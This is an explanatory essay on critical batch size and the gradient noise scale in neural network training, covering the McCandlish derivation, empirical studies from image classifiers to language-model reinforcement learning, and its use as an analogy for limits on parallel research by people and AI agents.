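# Critical batch size in neural network training as an analogy for limits on parallel research

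## What batch size is and why it is compared with parallel research

A neural network learns by adjusting itself to examples, usually a group at a time. The number of examples in a group is the batch size. Bigger batches let engineers split the work across more computer chips and finish training sooner, up to a limit called the critical batch size. Well past that limit, doubling the batch nearly doubles the computation and saves hardly any time.

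A similar question applies to research. Would a field with ten times as many researchers, or a laboratory running ten times as many experiments at once, reach its goals ten times sooner? Most people would guess not. For neural networks, a derivation, a formula and many measurements support the equivalent guess about batch size. How well these results apply to research depends on how closely research resembles training.

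### Walking downhill in fog

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means finding parameter values that give a low loss, which is a single number measuring how badly the network performs. For a language model, the loss might measure how poorly the network predicts the next word of a text. Each setting of the parameters has its own loss, so one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape and training as a search for low ground.

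The gradient is the direction and steepness of change in the loss as the parameters change. It points uphill. A training algorithm therefore moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, works out the gradient at the new spot and moves again:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each move goes. One such move is a step.

The true gradient is an average over all the data, so computing it would take a pass through the entire dataset for a single step. Stochastic gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, estimates it by drawing some training examples at random, computing a gradient from each one and averaging the results. Each training example is called a sample, and the number of samples used in one step is the batch size, B.

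A walker on a foggy hillside wants to reach the valley floor but cannot see the slope, so before each step the walker asks B guides which way is down. The guides are honest but have a poor sense of direction, and each errs in a different way. With one guide, the walker takes an erratic path that leads downhill only on average. With a hundred guides, most of the errors cancel. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent opinions, so a hundred guides give a bearing ten times as accurate as one guide does. The walker can then take longer steps with some confidence.

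With a million guides the bearing is nearly perfect, and a second million would not noticeably improve it. But even a perfect bearing is only accurate for nearby ground, because the slope of the hillside changes. After a certain distance the walker must stop and ask again, since no number of guides at the starting point can tell the walker the slope farther on.

Larger batches eventually stop speeding up training because averaging has little error left to cancel, and training still takes some minimum number of steps. In OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei reported that a statistic called the gradient noise scale roughly predicts the largest useful batch size. It measures how much the slopes estimated from single samples vary, relative to the size of the true slope.

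### Steps cost time, samples cost compute

A larger batch can shorten a training run, but at the expense of more computation. Steps must happen one after another because each starts from where the last one ended, so the number of steps determines how long training takes, at least on ideal hardware that loses no time passing messages between chips. Different chips can process the samples within a batch at the same time. The total number of samples, which is batch size times steps, determines the amount of computation and so, roughly, the financial cost.

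A hypothetical training run needs at least 10,000 steps, no matter how large the batch, and at least 10 million samples, no matter how small. In the simplest model of the trade-off, the run takes 10,000 steps plus 10 million divided by the batch size.

| Batch size | Steps (time) | Total samples (compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010,000 | 10.1 million |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
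| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

Raising the batch size from 10 to 100 makes training finish about nine times sooner for 9% more computation, but raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 only cuts the time by about half and takes fifty times as much computation. The critical batch size of this run is 1,000, the point at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of samples.

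The curve bends gradually, with no sharp change at 1,000, so the choice of an exact critical batch size is partly a convention, and published definitions differ slightly. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a compromise between time and compute, the threshold past which more parallelism brings diminishing returns. A companion article of the same title from the Kempner Institute places it where a bigger batch stops saving time unless it also uses more computation. Taken strictly, the second definition doesn't identify a clear point in the table, because total computation rises gradually from the first row.

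Real training runs follow the same pattern. In *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks*, Shallue and Dahl (2019) describe three regimes that they and their colleagues at Google saw in every case they tried. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of training steps. Then the returns diminish, and eventually a larger batch saves no steps, even on ideal hardware. The batch size at which this happens varies widely. One small image classifier gained nothing from batches above 1,024, while a larger one, trained on a different collection of images, was still speeding up at 65,536.

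### Experiments as samples, rounds as steps

In the analogy with research, an experiment corresponds to a training sample and a round of experiments to a training step. In each round, researchers choose all the experiments before seeing any of their results, then pool the results. A field with many researchers, or one researcher with many assistants, can run a large batch per round.

Suppose fifty groups each try one change to the standard recipe for training a language model. They publish their results, everyone reads them, and the field settles on a better recipe, which becomes the starting point for the next set of trials. That is one round with a batch size of fifty. With five thousand groups, the field would have a much surer idea of which changes help, but it would still have updated the recipe only once. If the goal is at least twenty rounds away and each round takes six months, reaching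 it will take at least ten years, however many researchers there are. Beyond some critical number of parallel researchers, adding more would hardly speed up the field.

Comparing batch size with parallel research assumes a lot about how researchers work. The examples in a batch all estimate the gradient at the same parameters, and the optimizer averages their estimates. Researchers often try quite different things, keep whatever works, and move on without waiting for everyone else to finish. The comparison could fail on any of these points and still be right that some work has to come after other work.

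The question has become pressing because of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A laboratory with enough chips can start another thousand agents in minutes, but adding agents cannot make a two-week training run finish in an afternoon. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) writes that more compute adds parallel streams of experiments but does not shorten any one of them. In the batch size analogy, agents increase the batch size much faster than they shorten each step.

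The batch, in this analogy the amount of research done in parallel, is already growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026 and summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports that agents at the company ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers had daily peaks that averaged four or more agents at once. Running time only measures activity, since an agent's workday may produce one useful experiment, ten, or none.

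There is some evidence that experiments are multiplying too. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown considerably, so agents do not account for all of the increase. The company expected overall progress to lag behind such counts because the supply of compute and the tasks hardest to automate would become bottlenecks. The critical batch size describes a slightly different limit. Even with unlimited chips and no tasks left for humans, a laboratory could still have to wait for one round of results before it could sensibly choose the next experiments.

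### Do researchers stack?

People argued about the limits of parallel research, without using mathematics, before AI agents made the question urgent. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack, in his sense, if a highly skilled team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time.

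Soares's evidence was mostly personal observation. Each person with real vision who joined the field had started in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of its best-known figures, had not sped up each other's research, and later arrivals had not sped up either of them. Helpers and support staff might make one such leader twice as fast. Soares had also tried and failed to get several leading researchers to work in the same direction.

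The argument then uses a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after thirty years of study along its own path. Adding a second leader, or a fiftieth, would not produce the answer any sooner than thirty years after the first one started. Soares granted that real paths differ in length, so extra people help at least a little.

Soares's argument reaches the same conclusion as the critical batch size, but for a different reason. Adding guides stops helping the walker once their pooled answer is good enough, whereas Soares's researchers never pool anything. Each is a separate walker on a separate hill, with hardly any guides. Both pictures have a minimum number of successive steps. Soares came closer to the original idea in an aside suggesting that the right path may be visible only to people who grew up with the previous generation's failures,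 so that each step takes a whole generation.

Some replies questioned the assumption that each approach takes a fixed thirty years. One reader pointed out that if the time is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of thirty years, the first success among n independent researchers arrives after 30/n years on average, so their efforts stack perfectly without any cooperation. The mathematics is right, but the assumption is strong because an exponential waiting time has no memory. A researcher who has worked for twenty-nine years is no closer to the answer than one who began today, so the model leaves out any progress that builds up.

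Another reader suggested a mixture, in which trying many approaches in parallel helps a lot but each approach needs some minimum time. Suppose every approach takes ten years of unavoidable work plus a random, memoryless wait that averages twenty years. With n researchers working in parallel, the first success then comes after 10 + 20/n years on average: thirty years for one researcher, twenty for two, twelve for ten, and just over ten for a thousand. Like the formula behind the table of training steps, this one has a fixed part plus a part inversely proportional to the number working in parallel. The critical number here is two researchers. The mechanism is different, because more researchers make an early lucky success more likely, while larger batches average out noise. But the practical advice would be much the same, and it would depend on how the thirty years divide between necessary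 work and luck.

Several people thought Soares had the wrong goal. They said most directions in a young field lead nowhere and nobody can tell which until someone explores them, so researchers should spread out and leave stacking until a promising direction turns up. Adding researchers would then raise the chance that at least one of them is on a good path. Others said the separate programmes did help one another, if slowly, because each failure saves the next newcomer from repeating it. One reply partly blamed the field's habits, saying that journals make academics build on earlier work, while alignment researchers enjoyed reinventing things and were praised for it. If that is correct, the failure to stack is due more to poor pooling than to the problem itself.

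The reply nearest to the batch-size idea borrowed from statistics, where a standard technique maps a space of possibilities by sending many random walkers through it. More walkers map it faster, but each must walk for some minimum time before its results are useful, so past some number the extra walkers are wasted. The question for any field is whether it has passed that number. The commenter, an outsider, offered a rough test: in a crowded field, even very productive people keep finding that somebody has already looked at their ideas. Alignment in 2023 did not look like that, so by this test the field had room for more people, whether or not one accepts Soares's thirty years.

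Another reader asked whether anyone had tried to estimate what fraction of the work has to be done in sequence. This is hard to estimate for a research field, because its history can't be rerun. It is easier for neural networks, because an experimenter can repeat the same training with a different batch size and count the steps. Shallue, Dahl and their colleagues trained more than 100,000 models to do this.

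## How the gradient noise scale is derived

Training the same network repeatedly at different batch sizes shows where larger batches stop helping, but it takes a great deal of computation. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked with OpenAI's Dota team on a way to estimate that point from a single run, described in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They first calculated how far one step can lower the loss when the gradient is only an estimate, then added up the steps over a whole run.

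### Averaging the samples

The network's parameters, θ, are a list of perhaps millions of numbers, and L(θ) is the loss at those parameters, averaged over all the data. The true gradient G is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter changes.

The batch's estimate of G is the average of its samples' gradients, g₁, g₂ and so on:

G_est = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

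If the samples are drawn at random from the data, each one's gradient equals G plus an error that averages to zero. G_est therefore equals G on average, and what matters is its typical distance from G.

The covariance matrix Σ describes the errors of a single sample's gradient. It is a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. The diagonal holds the variance (the average squared error) of each entry of the gradient, and the other cells record how far errors in two entries tend to go together. The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, so adding B of them multiplies the variance by B. Dividing the sum by B then divides its variance by B². The result is

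covariance of G_est = Σ / B

This is the same rule as in the example of the walker's guides, applied to every parameter at once. The sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, called its trace or tr(Σ), measures the total noise. It equals the average squared length of the error in a single sample's gradient.

### How far to move

Even a perfect gradient describes only the ground underfoot, so the next step in the derivation brings in curvature. Suppose training moves the parameters against some direction V, with learning rate ε. Close to θ, a quadratic formula approximates the loss:

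L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

GᵀV is the sum of the products of matching entries in G and V. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives, which show how the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter changes. VᵀHV combines these into one number, the curvature of the loss along V. The middle term is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is the penalty for going too far. It grows with the square of ε, so it eventually outweighs the gain wherever the loss curves upward along V.

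With the true gradient, V = G, and GᵀV becomes |G|², the squared length of the gradient. A little calculus gives the best learning rate and the resulting drop in the loss:

ε_max = |G|² / GᵀHG

ΔL_max = ½ |G|⁴ / GᵀHG

In practice training only has G_est, which is G plus the batch's error, ξ. The downhill term is the same on average, because ξ averages to zero. The curvature term splits into three parts: GᵀHG, a cross term 2GᵀHξ and ξᵀHξ. The cross term averages to zero too, but the last part does not, because squared errors cannot cancel one another. Its average is tr(HΣ)/B, the noise in each direction weighted by the curvature in that direction. McCandlish and colleagues skip this algebra, but *Two Clocks* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), sets it out line by line. The expected loss after the step is

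L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Gradient noise raises the expected loss only where the loss surface curves. On an even slope, the effects of straying in opposite directions would cancel out, but in a valley, straying to either side raises the loss.

Choosing the learning rate that makes this expression smallest gives the central result:

ε_opt = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

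B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

The gradient noise scale, B_noise, is the noise in one sample's gradient divided by the squared true gradient, with both weighted by curvature. Noise reduces the best learning rate and the progress per step by the same factor. A step makes half the greatest possible progress when the batch size equals B_noise, 9% when it is a tenth of B_noise, and 91% when it is ten times B_noise.

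Suppose a network has one parameter, the true slope is 1, the curvature is 4, and the standard deviation of the slopes from single samples is 10. The curvature cancels when there is only one parameter, so the noise scale is the noise variance divided by the squared slope, or 100/1 = 100. With a perfect gradient, the best learning rate is 1/4, which lowers the loss by 0.125. With a batch of 100, it is 1/8, which lowers the loss by 0.0625. With a single sample, it is 1/404, which lowers the loss by about 0.0012, roughly 1% of the reduction from a perfect gradient.

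Most of the benefit of a large batch comes from the longer step it permits. If the learning rate in this example stays at 1/404 while the batch grows without limit, progress per step only doubles, but retuning the learning rate makes it about a hundred times greater. With a batch of one sample, however, a learning rate of 1/4 raises the loss by more than 12 on average. In general, any learning rate more than twice the best one raises the loss.

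### A version that engineers can measure

For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, which makes the exact noise scale awkward to compute. If the landscape curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel from the formula, leaving

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The simplified noise scale, B_simple, is the total variance of a single sample's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. OpenAI gave this form in its own account of the research. For a batch of size B, the average squared error of the batch gradient is B_simple/B times the squared length of the true gradient, so signal and noise are the same size when B equals B_simple.

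McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic. Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradient is 1 in both directions, but the loss curves ten times as sharply in one direction as in the other. If single-sample gradients have a variance of 100 in one direction and 10 in the other, B_simple is 55 regardless of which direction has the larger variance. The exact noise scale is about 92 if the larger variance is in the sharply curved direction and about 18 if it is in the other. In their experiments, B_simple and the exact noise scale typically differed by only a small constant factor.

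The simplified version takes almost no extra computation to measure. Noise makes a batch gradient longer on average, so its expected squared length is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ). Training on several chips already provides both sizes, because each chip computes a gradient for its own share of the batch before the chips average their results. If ten chips handle ten samples each, and the squared lengths are 101 for a single chip's gradient and 11 for the averaged one, then |G|² is 1 and tr(Σ) is 1,000, so the noise scale is 1,000.

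Because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers (1,100 − 1,010 in this case), a 1% error in the first length shifts the estimate by about 14%. McCandlish and colleagues smoothed both quantities over many steps before dividing one by the other. Aach, Wang and colleagues used the same method in *OpenGNS* (2026) to record the noise scale across more than 400 training runs.

### From one step to a whole run

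Training with batch size B takes 1 + B_noise/B steps to make as much progress as one step with the true gradient. Each step uses B samples, so the total is B + B_noise.

Now suppose that a run would take S_min steps with the true gradient every time. The noise scale may change along the way, so let B_crit be its average over those steps. Adding up the steps and the samples gives

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

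E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

where S is the number of steps, E is the number of samples, and E_min = B_crit × S_min. Rearranging the last relation gives B_crit = E_min/S_min. McCandlish and colleagues combine the two formulas into one that leaves out the batch size:

(S/S_min − 1) (E/E_min − 1) = 1

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" obtained the critical batch size by fitting this curve to complete training runs, and the noise scale by measuring gradients. The theory predicts that the two roughly agree, so comparing them tests the theory.

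The formulas now explain the figures for the first section's hypothetical run, with its minimum of 10,000 steps and 10 million samples:

| Batch size | Progress per step, share of maximum | Steps | Samples | Extra samples to save one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 110,000 | 11 million | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 20 million | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 11,000 | 110 million | 100,000 |
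| 100,000 | 99% | 10,100 | 1.01 billion | 10 million |

The last column, B²/B_crit, is the number of extra samples needed to save one step by slightly increasing the batch size. Each tenfold increase in batch size multiplies this number by 100. At a batch size of 100,000, saving one more step takes as many extra samples as the minimum needed for the entire run.

The critical batch size also depends on the definition used. Aach and colleagues point out that McCandlish and colleagues put it where efficiency falls to 50%, while Zhang, Morwani and colleagues allow an overhead of only 20%. In this run, a batch size of 200 uses 20% more samples than the minimum, and it is a fifth of the critical batch size in the table.

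Under these formulas, smaller batches always use fewer samples. Grosse (2021) explains the intuition in *Stochasticity and Parellelism*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides. One hundred updates with one sample each require the same amount of arithmetic as one update with a hundred samples, but each small update after the first uses a gradient computed at more recent parameters.

If the noise scale changes during training, the batch size could change with it. The most efficient schedule sets the batch size in proportion to the square root of the current noise scale. Saving one more step then takes the same number of extra samples throughout the run, so moving samples from one part of the run to another would not help. Suppose the noise scale is 100 for the first half of the hypothetical run, counted in perfect steps, and 1,900 for the second half. The average is still 1,000, so the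 table does not change. The fixed batch of 1,000 needs 20,000 steps and 20 million samples, while a well-chosen schedule needs about 18,500 steps and 18.5 million samples, a modest saving. For a classifier of house numbers, McCandlish and colleagues predicted a gain of about 4%, though some of their test runs did better.

### What the derivation assumes

McCandlish and colleagues wrote that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", and they listed the main ones.

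The derivation finds the learning rate that is best for the next step only. "An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" reports that choosing the rate this way at every step leads to a poor training run. With a nearly exact gradient, the first few steps lowered the loss a lot and later ones hardly lowered it. In ordinary training with a fixed learning rate, updates tended to settle at about twice the locally best length. In the quadratic approximation a step of that length doesn't lower the loss, yet the networks went on learning. The paper's explanation is that the parameters bounce rapidly between the steep sides of a valley while moving slowly along its floor.

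This bouncing also breaks the assumption of good conditioning, that curvature is similar in all directions. When curvature varies widely, a learning rate that suits the high-curvature directions is too small for the low-curvature ones, and the formula for ΔL(B) gives an inaccurate estimate of the progress per step. McCandlish and colleagues still expected it to give the relative speeds of different batch sizes, which are all the trade-off curve depends on. Another problem is that the simplified noise scale, B_simple, blends parts of the gradient that can have very different noise scales, without regard to curvature.

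The noisy quadratic model, which follows the whole training run, gives some support to the local view. It keeps the bowl-shaped loss and the random errors, but it tracks the loss through every step and lets the curvature vary greatly between directions. The curves in Grosse's slides still show one range of batch sizes where noise limits progress and another where curvature does. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) reports that the model closely matches real networks on critical batch sizes and on how the learning rate should grow with the batch.

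The loss also has to be roughly quadratic over one step, which excludes landscapes where the curvature changes sharply within that distance. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that this assumption matters less than the others because single updates are usually small.

The learning rate matters more, because the formulas assume that someone has tuned it separately for every batch size. In the noisy quadratic model, a fixed learning rate lets the loss fall only to a floor, where noise pushes the parameters away from the minimum as fast as the gradient pulls them back. A larger batch lowers that floor. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, saw a pattern that fits this account when they trained language models at a constant learning rate. Small batches reached moderate losses with less data, as the 2018 formula predicts, but below a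 certain loss, larger batches needed less. Each target loss had a minimum batch size, and training with smaller batches could not reach that loss. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run, so this case is common.

*Two Clocks* examines the common rule that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, the critical batch size falls as the learning rate rises. If researchers instead tune the learning rate separately for each batch size, the critical batch size equals the noise scale and does not depend on the learning rate.

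The measured noise scale depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through training, the noise scale rose about sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. With a low learning rate, the parameters settle closer to a minimum of the loss, where the true gradient is small compared with the noise. A badly tuned learning rate can therefore make the measurement misleading.

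The step from Σ to Σ/B requires independent samples. If a batch is drawn without repeats from a finite dataset of N examples, the variance instead scales with 1/B − 1/N and is zero when the batch includes the whole dataset. Errors shared across samples are a bigger problem because averaging does not remove them, and experiments within one research field may well share such errors.

The derivation concerns only training loss, not how well the network handles new examples. Some earlier researchers had reported that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. McCandlish and colleagues pointed to the study by Shallue, Dahl and colleagues, who found no such effect after proper tuning.

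The derivation also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) object in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that engineers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. They argue that nobody knows what factor would convert B_simple into a critical batch size when the derivation's assumptions fail, or whether a fixed factor exists.

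Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, redid the derivation for an optimizer related to Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount. Noise matters there when it flips a sign. The new noise scale, B₁, is the sum of the entries' standard deviations divided by the sum of the entries' absolute sizes, with the result squared. Their argument guarantees that progress per step is at least (1 − √(B₁/B))² times the maximum. A batch four times B₁ guarantees 25% of the maximum and a batch a hundred times B₁ guarantees 81%, whereas the original formula gives 80% and 99% at the same multiples of its own noise scale. The 25% and 81% figures are lower bounds, so actual progress may be better, but the square root means that returns could diminish much more gradually than the 2018 curve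 implies.

The 2018 formula may also be wrong for small batches when training uses Adam. It implies that a batch of one uses data most efficiently, but Schaipp (2026) notes in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that experiments with AdamW, a variant of Adam, find a larger best batch size that grows with the amount of training data. Schaipp proposes a formula in which one part of the loss shrinks as the batch grows and another shrinks as the number of steps grows. With a fixed amount of data, a batch can therefore waste data by being too small as well as too large. When fitted to one large collection of language-model runs, the formula gives a best batch size roughly proportional to the 0.57 power of the amount of data, so ten times the data calls for a batch nearly four times as large.

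## How well the formula matches measured training runs

The 2018 theory predicts the shape of the trade-off curve and uses the gradient noise scale to predict where the curve bends. Either prediction can be wrong when the other is right, and the second has been wrong much more often.

### From house numbers to Dota

McCandlish and colleagues tested both predictions on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and agents that play video games. For each task, they trained at a range of batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate at each one. They then set a series of goals, such as error rates from 20% down to 0.4% for a classifier of house numbers. For each goal and batch size, they recorded the steps and samples used by the run that reached the goal fastest. They fitted the trade-off curve to these points to get the critical batch size.

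The curve has two fitted numbers for each goal, so it can always pass through two points. The other batch sizes therefore test the fit, and in most cases they also fell on the curve. The results for Atari games were noisier, partly because the team did not average over repeated runs, and some games strayed from the curve at very small batch sizes. With plain gradient descent, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

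McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction about position by measuring the simplified noise scale during a single well-tuned run of each task. The table gives its average over training, in images, tokens (words or pieces of words) or game frames.

| Task | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale | Noise scale ÷ critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds images) | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
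| Variational autoencoder (adds randomness) | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| House numbers | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Billion Word (language model) | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Atari games | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
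| Dota 2, five against five | above 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 | unknown |

McCandlish and colleagues concluded that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, which slightly overstates its accuracy. The noise scale was twenty times too small for both autoencoders, ten times too small for one-against-one Dota, and eight times too large for classifying house numbers. The researchers had no explanation for why it was too large on some tasks and too small on others.

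Still, the critical batch sizes in the table span a factor of 75,000 even without the last row, and the noise scale follows them across that range. If we leave out Atari, which is a range of games, and five-against-five Dota, ranking the tasks by noise scale gives the same order as ranking them by critical batch size, except that house numbers and CIFAR-10 change places. Someone who knew nothing about a task could use the noise scale to tell whether to try batches of hundreds or of hundreds of thousands.

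McCandlish and colleagues report critical batch sizes ranging from 20 for the autoencoder to more than 10 million for Dota, but the top figure is less certain. They did not measure the limit for five-against-five Dota because the necessary runs would have cost too much. Instead, they used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already training with as a lower bound.

Some of the error may come from ignoring curvature. For the house-number classifier, the team measured the exact noise scale, which came closer to the critical batch size than the simplified version did. When they trained the same classifier with the Adam optimizer, however, the simplified version was already very accurate.

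### A check without the theory

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) reported the Google study mentioned earlier in full in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They counted the steps needed to reach a chosen error rate on unseen data, without trying to predict anything from gradient noise. They did this for 35 workloads, each a combination of network, dataset and training algorithm. The datasets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences, and they trained 168,160 models in all.

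Most of that computation went into tuning. At every batch size, the team separately tuned the learning rate, its schedule if there was one, and usually the momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They typically ran 100 trials and kept the one that reached the goal in the fewest steps. If the best trial was near the edge of the search range, they searched again over a new range.

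The three regimes from the first section appeared every time. Perfect scaling, where doubling the batch halves the steps, ended at a batch size of 16 for some workloads and 8,192 for others. The largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to about 65,536.

The 2018 formula is compatible with these regimes, although it has no sharp boundaries between them. At a hundredth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch divides the number of training steps by 1.98, which is hard to distinguish from 2 in an experiment. At ten times the critical batch size, doubling saves 4.5% of the steps, which would be too small to notice in noisy data.

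The pattern also held when the team measured it differently. Making the error goal slightly stricter or looser moved the whole curve up or down but left the bends at nearly the same batch sizes, and measuring error on the training data made little difference. Larger batches never needed more steps than smaller ones.

Shallue and colleagues listed some weaknesses in their method. They chose the search ranges by hand. Runs with small batches take more steps, so they had more chances to record a low error by luck. The researchers also kept only the best trial, so their results don't show how hard it was to find. These weaknesses seem unlikely to have produced the same three regimes in 35 workloads.

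Shallue and colleagues could locate the bends only afterwards, by retuning at every batch size, and they recommended that engineers do the same. They also objected to earlier theories that calculate a threshold from a network's current parameters, because that threshold can change during training, so nobody can estimate one figure for the whole problem in advance. The same objection applies to the noise scale, which is why McCandlish and colleagues averaged it over a run.

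### Why one group saw much lower limits

Golmant, Feinberg and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time in *On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). They also described a linear phase, diminishing returns and stagnation, but found stagnation usually began at batches too small to fill the memory of their chips. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the gains were roughly linear up to a batch size of about 2,048. A language model could not match its baseline with batches larger than about 32, nor could a network that labels the parts of street scenes with batches larger than about 64.

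Golmant and colleagues set the learning rate in a way that made large batches look worse than they need to. They picked a rate that worked for a small batch, then either kept it for all batch sizes or raised it by a fixed rule. When they raised it in proportion to the batch size, the CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy fell from 92% at a batch of 2,048 to 13% at 8,192, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The rule caused this collapse, since accuracy at 8,192 was still 87% when the learning rate was left unchanged.

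They also trained every batch size for the same number of passes through the data. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so a larger batch can match a smaller one only while scaling is perfect. Shallue and colleagues thought the learning-rate rules probably explained why Golmant and colleagues had not found the three regimes consistently across tasks, and Shallue's retuned runs support this.

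The more pessimistic results are still useful because they describe what happens without extensive tuning, and few engineers can run a hundred trials at each batch size. The curves of Shallue and colleagues show the best that larger batches can achieve, and a team that scales up with a rule of thumb may get much less.

### Measuring the limit directly

Merrill and colleagues doubted that the noise scale applies to networks trained with Adam, so they developed a way to measure the critical batch size directly that takes less compute. They tested it on two language models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which have about one and seven billion parameters. From a saved copy of a partly trained model, they launched several branches with different batch sizes, raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and trained each branch on 2 billion tokens.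 They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller one. They repeated this from copies saved at different points to see how the critical batch size changed during training.

The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models. The simplified noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for OLMo 7B it did not follow the same trend.

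The branching test could be too lenient. Merrill and colleagues chose its loss tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily, and each branch trains for only 2 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 608 billion in their full pretraining runs. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a branch learning at half speed might stay within the tolerance, which would make the test overstate the critical batch size.

Their full-length runs resolve most of this worry. They trained OLMo 1B three times on the same amount of data, once with a batch of 1,024 documents, once with a batch of 4,096, and once with a "warmup" that began at 1,024 and doubled twice as the measured limit rose.

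| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

Merrill and colleagues emphasised the warmup run, which took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and finished with a slightly lower loss. But the gap between the best and worst of the three losses is about 0.007, less than the tolerance they had set for noise. A batch four times as large barely raised the training loss, so the critical batch size must have been in the thousands of documents for most of the run. A noise scale orders of magnitude lower cannot be right for this model. The large batch may have hurt performance elsewhere, since the run at 4,096 did about 2% worse than the run at 1,024 on a set of question-answering tasks.

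*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same institute, adopts the branching definition for deciding when a larger batch is worthwhile. It calls the simplified noise scale "a useful intuition for the turnover, not an exact critical-batch estimator". It treats how much to raise the learning rate as a separate question. In one run of about 2 trillion tokens, Tao and colleagues increased the batch in stages from 1 million to about 25 million tokens. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size left visible bends in the loss curve at the later increases. An exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.5 worked better in their internal tuning, although it makes the learning rate only 2% higher for a doubled batch. They chose 0.53 by trial and do not present it as a general law.

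### Reinforcement learning for language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical batch size as the smallest tested batch size that needs at most twice as many steps as the one needing the fewest. If the test includes very large batches, this matches the 2018 definition.

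Each run trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, until it scored 77% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, in this case eight. The learning rate increased with the square root of the batch size, and all runs used the same hardware.

| Prompts per step | Steps to target | Answers used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
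| 64 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
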